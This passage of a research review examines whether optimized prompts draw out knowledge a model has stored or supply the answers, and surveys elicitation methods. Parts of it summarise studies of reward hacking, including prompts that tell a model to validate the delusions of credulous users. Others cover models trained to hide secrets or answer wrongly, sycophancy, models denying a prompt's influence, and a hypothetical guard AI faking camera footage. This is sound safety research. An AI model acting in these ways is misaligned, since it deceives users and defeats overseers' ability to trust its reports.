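Gemma 2 had been able to answer most of the questions all along, but the scoring had missed this. Wording still mattered for some questions. Human checkers read the answers to 50 questions from each set and found that Gemma 2 got 73 percent of the questions either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the figure was only 52 percent, perhaps because Gemma 2 was guessing at many of them.

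*JudgeSense* (2026) raises the objection that a model used as a judge may itself be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models picked the better of two responses to each of ten questions, under two equivalent sets of instructions. One model made the same choice under both sets on eight questions, and the other on seven. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which makes the task much easier, and its verdicts closely matched the human checkers'. An opinion question has no correct answer to give a judge, so their result doesn't show that opinions are equally stable.

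Schwager and colleagues scored answers using the probabilities of the option symbols, which may have exaggerated the effects they found. The scoring method can't easily explain the response bias in the 56 models, because Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern whether they used probabilities or generated answers.

### Measuring the spread

Even when a model has no single answer to a question, researchers can measure the distribution of its answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this distribution is the right description of a model's values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and compared the results with survey data from about 95,000 people. The models' answers varied around a stable center. Differences in where the answers were centered accounted for about 92 percent of the statistical distance between the models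 and human populations, and differences in how widely they were spread accounted for the rest.

Many models' answers were also less spread out than those of any national population. This result is less surprising because it compares one model with many different people. A fixed preference for one end of the answer scale would also keep a model's answers close together, so measuring the spread also requires statements with opposite meanings.

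The spread has two parts that researchers should keep separate. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p under a particular wording, and p̄ is the average of p over many wordings. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total variation in the answers. On the right, the first term is the random variation under a fixed wording, and the second is the effect of changing the wording. Consider two models that both say "yes" half the time overall:

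| Model | Under each wording | Total | Random variation | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | Always "yes" under half the wordings, always "no" under the others | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Someone who asked Model B the same question in the same words a thousand times would conclude that it was completely certain of its answer. Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty under one wording at a time, which may be why it did not predict the effect of changing the wording.

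The second term also depends on which wordings the researcher includes, and no list of wordings is obviously the right one. For most purposes, a reasonable choice is the range of ways people would actually ask the question. A prompt search instead looks for an extreme. Suppose a model's chance of saying "yes" averages 50 percent over ordinary wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Among 1,000 randomly chosen wordings, the one most favorable to "yes" would produce that answer about 82 percent of the time, and the one most favorable to "no" would still produce "yes" about 18 percent of the time. Both results would be correct measurements of the same unchanged model, but neither would be a good estimate of how it usually answers.

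## Tests that separate stored answers from supplied ones

A model that scores 90 percent under an optimized prompt may have stored the answers, taken them from the prompt, or gone along with whatever the prompt suggested. Choosing among these explanations is a question of what social scientists call construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes as whether a measurement accurately reflects what researchers want to measure. A score alone can't settle that, so researchers have to change one possible source of the answers and see whether the score changes too.

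The random-model control separates stored answers from supplied ones by removing everything the weights had learned, but it misses answers that a prompt search supplies through the model's knowledge of English. Excess description length (EDL), which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model absorbs from training examples, requires access to the training process. Most other tests need only the model's output, though several are proposals that no study has yet tried on optimized prompts.

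### Demand bounding

Economists also worry about demand effects. In the dictator game, a participant receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Participants may give more if they suspect that the researcher hopes to see generosity. Researchers usually try to hide what they expect, but they can't be sure that nobody has guessed.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) deliberately pushed participants in both directions instead. They told some participants that they expected people to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected people to give less. A stronger version said that participants would do the researchers a favor by giving more, or less. Let a⁺ be the average gift after a push upward, a⁻ the average after a push downward, and a the "natural" gift that people would make with no wish to please the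 researcher. The method assumes that

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺.

"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. The researchers pushed some participants toward higher responses and others toward lower ones, then compared the two groups' averages. When the researchers only said which response they expected, the averages were typically 0.13 standard deviations apart, and never more than 0.29. When they openly asked for that response as a favor, the averages were typically 0.6 apart, and 1.06 at most. So accidental hints in an ordinary experiment probably don't matter much, but people change their behavior considerably when a researcher openly asks them to.

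The method also bounds differences between groups. In one task, people pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, and those who earned a small bonus for their score pressed more than those who didn't. The weak pushes bounded the effect of the bonus between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, and the strong ones bounded it between 0.23 and 1.21, a wider range that still excludes zero.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether a dishonest researcher could use strong pushes to reverse the well-known finding that people usually value a small chance of winning too highly and a large chance too little. They asked some students to value a one-in-ten chance of $10 lower than they normally would, and others to value a nine-in-ten chance higher. The students still overvalued the small chance by 74 cents and undervalued the large one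 by $2.89. All three directional findings they tested persisted, both in the laboratory and online. The pushes did produce a false effect in larger online samples when the true effect was almost exactly zero. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

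The bounds are valid only if their assumptions hold, including that people generally do what they are asked. When participants played the same game twice, the second time with a strong request to change their choice in a particular direction, about 65 percent moved in that direction, 30 percent didn't move and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction.

The push must also outweigh any hint already in the experiment. In the paper's model, a participant treats the design and the push as two signals of what the researcher wants. Each signal h is +1 for "more" or −1 for "less", and has a reliability p between 0 and 1. The participant's overall belief is then

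(h₁p₁ + h₂p₂) / (1 + h₁p₁h₂p₂).

Suppose the design hints at "more" with a reliability of 0.3. Adding a push toward "less" with a reliability of 0.6 results in −0.3/0.82, or about −0.37, so the participant gives less than the natural amount and the lower bound holds. If the push has a reliability of 0.2, the result is 0.1/0.94, or about +0.11, so the participant still gives more than the natural amount and the lower bound is too high. A very strong push avoids this error but makes the bounds wider than necessary.

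Finally, the method assumes that the push changes only what participants think the researcher wants. If it also changes how they understand the game, it changes the natural gift, and the bounds may not contain the original gift. This assumption is the hardest to carry over to language models.

### Searching for an answer and for its opposite

To adapt the method, a researcher would search for a prompt that produces a given answer and search equally thoroughly for one that produces a competing answer. Both searches would use the same starting prompt, number of candidates, number of training questions and rule for picking a winner. The researcher would then compare the two winning prompts on held-out questions. No study has yet run this full test, and the figures in the next two examples are invented.

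Suppose someone wants to know whether a model thinks a wealth tax is fair. The searches use some wordings of the question and hold out others. With an ordinary prompt, the model says "yes" 70 percent of the time. One search finds a prompt that makes it say "yes" 99 percent of the time, and the other finds one that makes it say "no" 98 percent of the time. The bounds on "yes" are therefore 2 and 99 percent, which exclude almost nothing. Both searches show that the model complies with prompts. It may still lean toward "yes" under ordinary wordings, but the 99 percent is not evidence of that. This outcome is realistic because *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models can generally argue either side of a debate about equally well.

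Suppose the questions are about the home cities of 1,000 companies, and the researcher assigns each company a false answer. The searches use half of the companies. The search for true answers finds a prompt that gets 90 percent of the held-out companies right, while the search for false answers finds one that produces only 20 percent of the assigned answers. If the search were supplying the answers, it should have supplied false ones about as easily as true ones, so the gap suggests that the model had stored most of the true ones. If a search can supply 20 percent of any list, the earlier formula for guessing gives a stored share of (90 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 88 percent. This estimate is probably a little high, because it is harder to get false answers from a model that has stored the true ones.

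The result depends heavily on how the researcher picks the false answers. Shuffling the true answers among the companies keeps each city as common as before, so a prompt that makes the model say "London" every time does equally well on the true and false lists. But shuffling also removes any link between names and places, such as German-named companies being mostly in German cities, so guesses based on names would help only the search for true answers. The researcher could instead swap cities consistently, so that every Paris company is listed in Tokyo. This preserves the patterns in names, but a model could then produce the false answers by recalling the true city and swapping it. A careful study would probably use both kinds of false list.

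For yes-or-no facts, success in both directions is evidence that the model stored the answers, whereas for the opinion about the wealth tax it was evidence of compliance. The only false answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the true one, and a single word such as "lie" could be enough to produce it. Suppose "yes" is correct for half of the questions. A model with no relevant information should get about half of the held-out questions right under any prompt. If a search finds a prompt that makes the model get 95 percent of them wrong, the model must have had information about which answers were right.

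Batorski and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment with optimized prompts, a search for wrong answers. But their search accepted any wrong answer, which is much easier to find than a particular one.

Another reason to test many facts at once is that a search covering only one question can produce a prompt that names the false answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models gave in more often when a user named a specific wrong answer than when the user only challenged the original answer.

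*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) also tested both directions, but without a search. A user stated an opinion to Llama 3 8B and, in a separate conversation, the opposite opinion. On seven of 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, the model mostly agreed with both, at an average rate of 93 percent. On well-established facts, it agreed with false statements less than 6 percent of the time and with true ones 55 to 100 percent of the time. It also agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the reverse about as often, which suggests that its agreement was not flattery.

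A model that agrees with both sides may still have a leaning. Llama mostly agreed with both sides on the ethics of zoos. When Buchan altered the model's internal activity in a way that nearly eliminated its agreement on the other two-sided topics, its answers about zoos changed much less than expected. Buchan suggests that training may have given Llama a stance on zoos that only looks like flattery.

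In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tried to sway five families of models toward each side of moral choices, such as which of two groups to save. These attempts, mostly single sentences, shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47 percent of the time without any attempt to sway it. Adding a sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor changed this to 2 or 95 percent, depending on the group named.

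On the choice of whom to save, 17.7 percent of the significant effects went against the push, as did 10.5 percent on a test of social bias. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the share was about three quarters on both. This would invalidate bounds based on a prompt's intended effect. It matters less for a prompt search, which selects prompts by their measured effect. If a prompt meant to elicit "yes" makes the model say "no", the search for "no" can use it.

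Pushing a model in both directions can also reveal a leaning that the ordinary question does not. When a model showed no detectable preference without a push on these two tests, it still responded significantly more to a push in one direction than in the other in about 40 percent of cases.

### The natural answer

A person's natural answer is what they would say with no wish to please the researcher. Researchers can sometimes observe something close to it by studying people who don't know they are in an experiment. A model produces nothing without an input, so nobody can observe its unprompted answer. Someone has to choose the instructions, the answer format and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that 12 published studies varied widely in such choices.

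The tendency to please is also harder to remove from a model. Developers train chat models to do what users want, so a version without that tendency would be a different model rather than the same one answering naturally.

An optimized prompt can also introduce a new argument, a false fact or a character to play. The model is then in effect answering a different question, which violates the assumption that the prompt changes only what the researcher seems to want. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in models, found that one sentence describing a character could erase or reverse an effect.

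The average over ordinary wordings is a workable substitute for the natural answer. The bounds from a thorough search may be too wide to say much about that average, as they were for the wealth tax. Economists can narrow their bounds by using a weaker push, and the nearest equivalent is a smaller search. Take the earlier model whose chance of saying "yes" averages 50 percent over ordinary wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a search picks the most extreme wordings from a random sample, the expected bounds are roughly as follows:

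| Wordings tried | Lowest chance of "yes" | Highest chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 82% |

Reporting the bounds for several search sizes would show how much searching it takes to overturn a model's ordinary answer. This is also only a proposal.

### Invented items as placebos

Bishop measured how readily people give opinions on something that doesn't exist by asking about an imaginary Public Affairs Act. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built a much larger test of this kind for models. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. When asked what such a term meant, six models made up an answer 33.4 percent of the time. When asked whether the thing existed, they treated it as real 16.2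 percent of the time. Gemma 3 made things up in 73.3 percent of its replies, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 7.3 percent.

A researcher could add invented items to the held-out questions used to test an optimized prompt. If a model given the musical genre prompt answers "jazz" as confidently for invented musicians as for real ones, its answers about the real ones probably don't come from knowledge of them. Invented names can still contain clues, so a model may assign an Italian-sounding singer to opera, but such answers show how much the name alone contributes. The test needs only a few hundred extra questions and works on models whose weights aren't public, but no study seems to have used it on optimized prompts.

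Invented items would also improve the search for false answers, because the model has no true answers about them that could interfere. In the example with 1,000 companies, a researcher could run the same search on invented companies, with answers that follow the same overall patterns. Suppose that search produced 35 percent of the held-out answers. The estimate of what the model had stored would then fall from 88 percent to (90 − 35)/(100 − 35), or about 85 percent.

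A prompt can pass a placebo test by making the model decline too often. Jung and Gonen found that models which decline more questions about invented things also tend to decline more questions about real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) guards against this by including obscure real places such as Nauru and real places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu. (Nauru is a slightly unfortunate choice for a question about capitals, because it has no official one.)

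The invented items also need to be new. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates newly made-up items from fictional ones, such as words in Dothraki, a language from a television series. Dothraki probably appears in a model's training text, so a confident answer about it may be recalled.

### Reversed wordings and "don't know"

Pairs of opposite statements, like those in personality tests, would also expose an optimized prompt that makes a model say "yes" to everything. A researcher can search for a prompt with one wording and test it with the reverse, which takes little extra work. Current models often fail such tests even without an optimized prompt. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared models' survey answers with people's and found that many models had a stronger tendency to agree, by 0.69 standard deviations in GPT-5.5 and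 1.26 in Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

However, a failed test doesn't show exactly what went wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that one model answered most negated statements as if the "not" were missing. This pattern fits misreading better than a general tendency to agree.

A model can pass the test because the prompt supplied the position. If an optimized prompt states that the model opposes taxes, the model will probably answer both wordings consistently, whether or not it held that position before. The researcher therefore also needs the model's answers to both wordings under plain prompts.

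Offering a "don't know" option is meant to remove forced guesses, and in surveys of people it greatly reduced how often they gave opinions about obscure laws. A model's use of the option depends on its willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that training could change how often a model chose "I don't know", even on questions it answered correctly when the option wasn't offered.

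*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave models political questions with a neutral option. The models chose that option 37.9 percent of the time, but less than 2 percent of the time under a strong political framing. An optimized prompt could have the same effect. So if a model stops saying "don't know" under an optimized prompt, the prompt may have helped it recall an answer or merely made it less cautious. For factual questions, researchers can partly distinguish between these explanations by checking how many of the additional answers are correct.

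### Transfer to another model

A readable prompt that contains the answers should work on any model that can understand it. A researcher could give the prompt to a second model that reads English well but lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one whose training ended before the events occurred. If the second model improves as much as the first, the prompt probably supplied the answers. The test would also detect a prompt that supplies an answer through word association, as when "acid" leads to "jazz", provided the second model has learned that those words go together.

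If the gain disappears on the second model, the result is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have depended on the first model's knowledge or on a quirk of that model. Prompts made of odd strings of words are especially likely to work on only one model. A successful transfer between two ordinary models is also ambiguous, because both were probably trained on the same websites and store many of the same facts.

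Batorski and colleagues gave prompts optimized for OLMo-3-7B to two smaller models, and concluded that such prompts transfer poorly across both models and tasks. Their figures support this much better for tasks than for models. When the task stayed the same, the smaller models scored only 1 to 5 points lower than with prompts optimized for them in five of six comparisons, and 15 points lower in the other. These small gaps are still weak evidence of successful transfer, because the smaller models gained little from spurious prompts anyway. The test requires a second model that lacks the answers, and no study seems to have chosen one on that basis.

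### Consequences outside the search

If a model has stored a fact that guides its behavior, the fact should affect answers that the prompt search never rewarded. Suppose an optimized prompt makes a model say that a company is based in Osaka. The researcher can ask, without the optimized prompt, which time zone the head office is in or which language its local staff probably speak. Removing the prompt is essential because a capable model could work out these answers from a prompt that mentions Osaka. If the model's answers fit Osaka without the prompt, the search probably uncovered something the model had stored.

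*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used a similar test on false facts that researchers had trained into a model's weights. After training on false capitals, a version of Gemma stated 11 of 12 when asked directly. When it later had to choose a card, it chose the one that matched the false capital on 26 of 300 boards, compared with 8 of 300 for a version trained on true statements. Even that small difference may not show that the model used the false capitals, because the training had made Gemma worse at the task in general. So a model can repeat an answer reliably while hardly using it elsewhere. These answers came from changes to the weights, though, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on answers from an optimized prompt.

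The main difficulty is writing good follow-up questions. A model might fail them because it can't do the reasoning, even though it has stored the fact. It might also pass by guessing which answers usually go together. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested seven chains of cause and effect linking attitudes toward change, engagement at work and job performance. All seven were essentially absent in data from people, but the typical model's answers showed two of them. Follow-up questions about arbitrary details, such as a time zone, are therefore better than questions a model could answer from a stereotype.

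### Reading the prompt

When the prompt is in plain language, a researcher can start by reading it, which is enough to spot supplied facts such as those about Madeira in GEPA's HotpotQA prompt.

In one study, researchers tested whether prompts written by GEPA openly describe the behavior they induce. They compared these prompts with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that changes a model's weights to increase a reward. The reward in each of the three tasks had a deliberate flaw that a model could exploit, which is known as reward hacking. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the reward favored choosing it. In another, the reward favored confirming users' delusions, but only for users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the last, a model built chains of words and criticized its own work, and could get a higher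 reward by not mentioning flaws.

Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking strategy. One told the model to work out from the user's history whether the user was a skeptic or a believer, then debunk the delusion for skeptics and validate it for believers. Models that had learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned their strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

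The researchers then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions. Hacking generally fell, and performance on what the researchers wanted improved. This is much better evidence than reading the instructions alone, because it shows that the deleted sentences helped cause the behavior.

Some less obvious instructions remained after the deletions and still caused hacking. In the multiple-choice task, some hints were fake grading scripts. Merely telling the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Examples in a prompt can also induce a behavior without explaining it. A thorough test would therefore delete each sentence in turn and measure what changes, which takes many more runs.

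In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization. The researchers point out that an optimized prompt need not mention a hack that the model already uses, so anyone who relies on the prompt to find every hack could miss some. But such cases help separate stored behavior from supplied behavior. If a behavior appears under the plain prompt and remains after the deletions, the search probably didn't supply it.

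Asking the model what influenced it is not a good substitute for testing. Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether the prompt contained any attempt to influence their choice. In 78 percent of the cases where such an attempt had significantly backfired, the model identified the attempt but denied that it had made any difference.

Reading a prompt is a poor way to tell whether it supplies the answer if the prompt is an odd string of words. "Explorers voting municipal" made BERT answer "bishop", which few readers would have predicted. A continuous prompt is made of vectors and has no words to read. Earlier researchers converted each vector to a nearby word, but the resulting text can be arbitrary or contradictory even when the prompt works well.

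Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model describe the whole prompt instead. They ran the model on a continuous prompt and recorded its internal activity. They gave it a list of task descriptions followed by placeholders, and replaced its activity at the placeholders with the recorded activity. The model continued the list with a description of its own. For a prompt optimized to classify film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally became more accurate as the prompts performed better.

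The method also revealed shortcuts. In a set of sentence pairs, certain words happen to appear more often with certain answers. When a prompt's description mentioned such a word, the prompt tended to make the model favor the matching answer. A similar description of OptiPrompt's vectors might show that they bias the model toward "jazz", but no study has tested this.

However, the descriptions are too short to list hundreds of supplied facts, and an inaccurate description may only mean that the decoding failed. Ramati and colleagues also didn't test whether editing a description and converting it back into a prompt would change the model's answers. Their evidence is correlational, so it is weaker than the evidence from deleting sentences.

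### What each view predicts

Reading the prompt and adding invented items take the least work, so they are good tests to start with. The two-direction search takes at least twice as much work as an ordinary search, but it tests most directly whether the same effort could have produced another answer.

| Test | Model had stored the answer | Search supplied the answer | No settled answer | Use on optimized prompts so far |
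|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in both directions | Many true answers, few specified false ones | True and false answers about equally often | Both sides of an opinion succeed | Only a search for any wrong answer |
| Invented items | Confident answers mostly for real items | Similar answers for real and invented items | Answers vary with the wording | Proposal |
| Reversed wordings | Consistent under plain prompts too | Consistent only under the optimized prompt, if at all | Inconsistent under plain prompts | Proposal |
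| "Don't know" option | Additional answers are mostly correct | Additional answers match the prompt's suggestion | Use of the option varies with the wording | Proposal |
| Transfer to a model that lacks the knowledge | Gain disappears | Gain remains if the prompt is readable | No clear prediction | Only between ordinary models |
| Consequences under a plain prompt | Fit the answer | Don't fit it | Vary with the wording | Proposal |
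| Reading the prompt and deleting parts | Answer survives the deletions | Answer disappears with the part that supplied it | Harmless edits also change the answer | Yes, for reward hacking |

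## Eliciting knowledge that people cannot check

Most tests of an optimized prompt, including the two-direction search, need questions whose answers the researcher already knows. But an optimized prompt would be most useful for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a very long program contains a hidden security flaw. People could label some easier questions of the same kind, search for a prompt on those, and hope that it also works on the hard ones.

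Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why that hope may fail. They considered how to get a model to report what it has worked out when people can't check the report.

### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would like best. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, and another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

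A predictor that correctly forecasts the faked footage must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they can see what happened, including clumsy attempts at tampering.

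Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** takes what the predictor represents, such as which object is at each position in the room, and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

People judge the simple cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when a theft is good enough to fool people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

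It is unclear which reporter training would produce. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they note that any mistakes in the human labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them.

### Why prompt search has the same problem

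A prompt search also scores prompts against labels that people wrote. Suppose one prompt makes a model state what it has worked out, and another makes it state what a careful person would conclude. If the labels are correct, the two prompts get the same score. Testing on held-out questions doesn't distinguish them, because people labeled those questions too. The search's choice between them then depends on something irrelevant, such as the starting prompt or luck.

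The following example uses invented figures. A researcher wants to know which programs contain a security flaw. Reviewers judge short programs reliably, but they call nearly every long program safe, even though half of them have a flaw. The model's own analysis is correct for 98 percent of short programs and 90 percent of long ones. The model can also predict a reviewer's verdict 98 percent of the time. The first three numeric columns show how often each prompt's answers match the labels on short programs, and the last shows how often its answers are correct on long ones.

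| What the prompt makes the model state | Correct labels | 5% random errors | 5% predictable errors | Long programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it has worked out | 98 | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| What a reviewer would conclude | 98 | 93 | 98 | 50 |

Random errors lower both scores equally, because the model cannot predict them with either prompt. Predictable errors, such as trusting any program with reassuring comments, lower only the better prompt's score. The search would then select the prompt that is useless on long programs, and nobody would find out, because nobody could calculate the last column.

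Reading the winning prompt might help if it mentions reviewers, but an instruction such as "answer as an experienced security auditor would" could produce either behavior. A transfer test wouldn't show which one it produced, because neither prompt contains the answers. The best remedy is probably to include questions that people used to get wrong and can now answer, such as questions about programs whose flaws were discovered years later. Even a few dozen of these would distinguish the two prompts in the example, provided the model had not read about the flaws in training.

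### Models trained to answer wrongly

Researchers can measure the equivalent of the last column by building a model that has information about the truth but says something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

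They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on only Alice's easiest questions. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on these questions, so a probe could have learned to detect either one, much like the two reporters. Testing the probes on Bob's hardest questions showed which they had learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. A probe trained on Bob's own answers did this 53 percent of the time on his hard questions, and one trained on correct answers did it 87 percent of the time on Alice's. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 79 percent on Bob's hard ones, so it recovered

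(79 − 53) / (87 − 53), or about three quarters of the gap.

The figure was 89 percent when the probe's training questions were not limited to easy ones. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap for product reviews and 40 percent for science questions.

This is good evidence that a model can keep information about the truth while giving wrong answers. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the researchers added in a brief final round of training, usually by adjusting only a small set of extra weights. A model that had learned human mistakes throughout its training might not represent the truth separately, or might represent it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

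### Models that keep secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* comes closer to testing prompts. Besides the model that conceals the user's gender, the researchers trained one to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it, and another to follow an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, while refusing to reveal it. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

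The secret-keeping models had been trained to resist direct and trick questions. Even so, the auditor identified the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time when the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", were written for it. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own also succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The training seems to have taught the models to keep secrets mainly in their usual role in a conversation. Both approaches did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

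The opening "My secret is:" contains no information about the user, so it can't have supplied the answer "female". Because there are only two possible answers, the evidence comes from the success rate over many trials and from having both male and female versions of the model. The researchers chose the opening using a validation set for which they knew the secrets. An auditor facing an unknown secret would have to reuse openings that had worked on other models.

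Secrets may be unusually easy to extract from models that researchers trained to keep them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) instead studies Chinese models that give false or misleading answers on censored topics. Omitting the usual chat formatting, putting example answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty most reliably made the answers more truthful. The strongest methods also worked on large models such as DeepSeek-R1. Asking a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. These results are encouraging because nobody designed the models as a test. However, the researchers could check the answers because the censored facts are public knowledge.

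### Searching without human labels

If human labels can't distinguish the two reporters, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "yes" and "no" and records the model's internal activity for each version. It subtracts the average activity for all the "yes" versions and for all the "no" versions, which mostly removes the effect of the word itself. A probe then turns the remaining activity into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "yes" and "no" versions are true. The method looks for the probe that minimizes the average of

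[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if at least one of them is near zero, which rules out a probe that always answers 50 percent.

This probe was right 71.2 percent of the time across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' ordinary outputs, corrected for a bias toward one answer. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. So the misleading prompt had changed the model's answers without removing the information from its internal activity.

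Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties other than truth fit the formula equally well. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with any given property, such as containing the letter "q", and the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, which is the best possible score, although the probe would have detected nothing about truth.

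The proof doesn't show that the search will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the opinion matched the proposed answer, but that wouldn't be knowledge of the review either.

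The choice of prompt mattered even without such distractions. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who answers literally and avoids myths. Probing a model's internals therefore still requires choosing a prompt, and without labels nobody would have known that the Professor Smith prompt was better.

### Letting the model label its own examples

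Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. For a set of examples x with labels y, their method maximizes

α × (sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ and all the other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less and less often as the search continues.

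The finished labels can serve as worked examples in a prompt, up to 160 of them in one task, or as fine-tuning data. When they are used in a prompt, the method is effectively a prompt search scored by the model's own probabilities.

Models fine-tuned on their own labels did nearly as well as those fine-tuned on correct ones. They were 77.0 percent accurate at checking school mathematics, compared with 78.1 percent for models given correct labels, and 90.9 percent accurate on common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 percent. At choosing the better of two chatbot replies, accuracy was 68.0 percent after fine-tuning on the model's own labels and 65.5 percent after fine-tuning on labels from people. The task most relevant to knowledge that people lack was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People guessed correctly about 60 percent of the time, and the model fine-tuned on its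 own labels did so about 80 percent of the time.

The method did no better than guessing on data built so that the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. This is a limitation for teaching a model new preferences, but it is reassuring here because the search did not supply a preference that the model lacked.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods achieve most of the gain. Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so that part of the gain must come from the model, probably because the examples make the task clearer. Feeding the model's answers back to it as new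 examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

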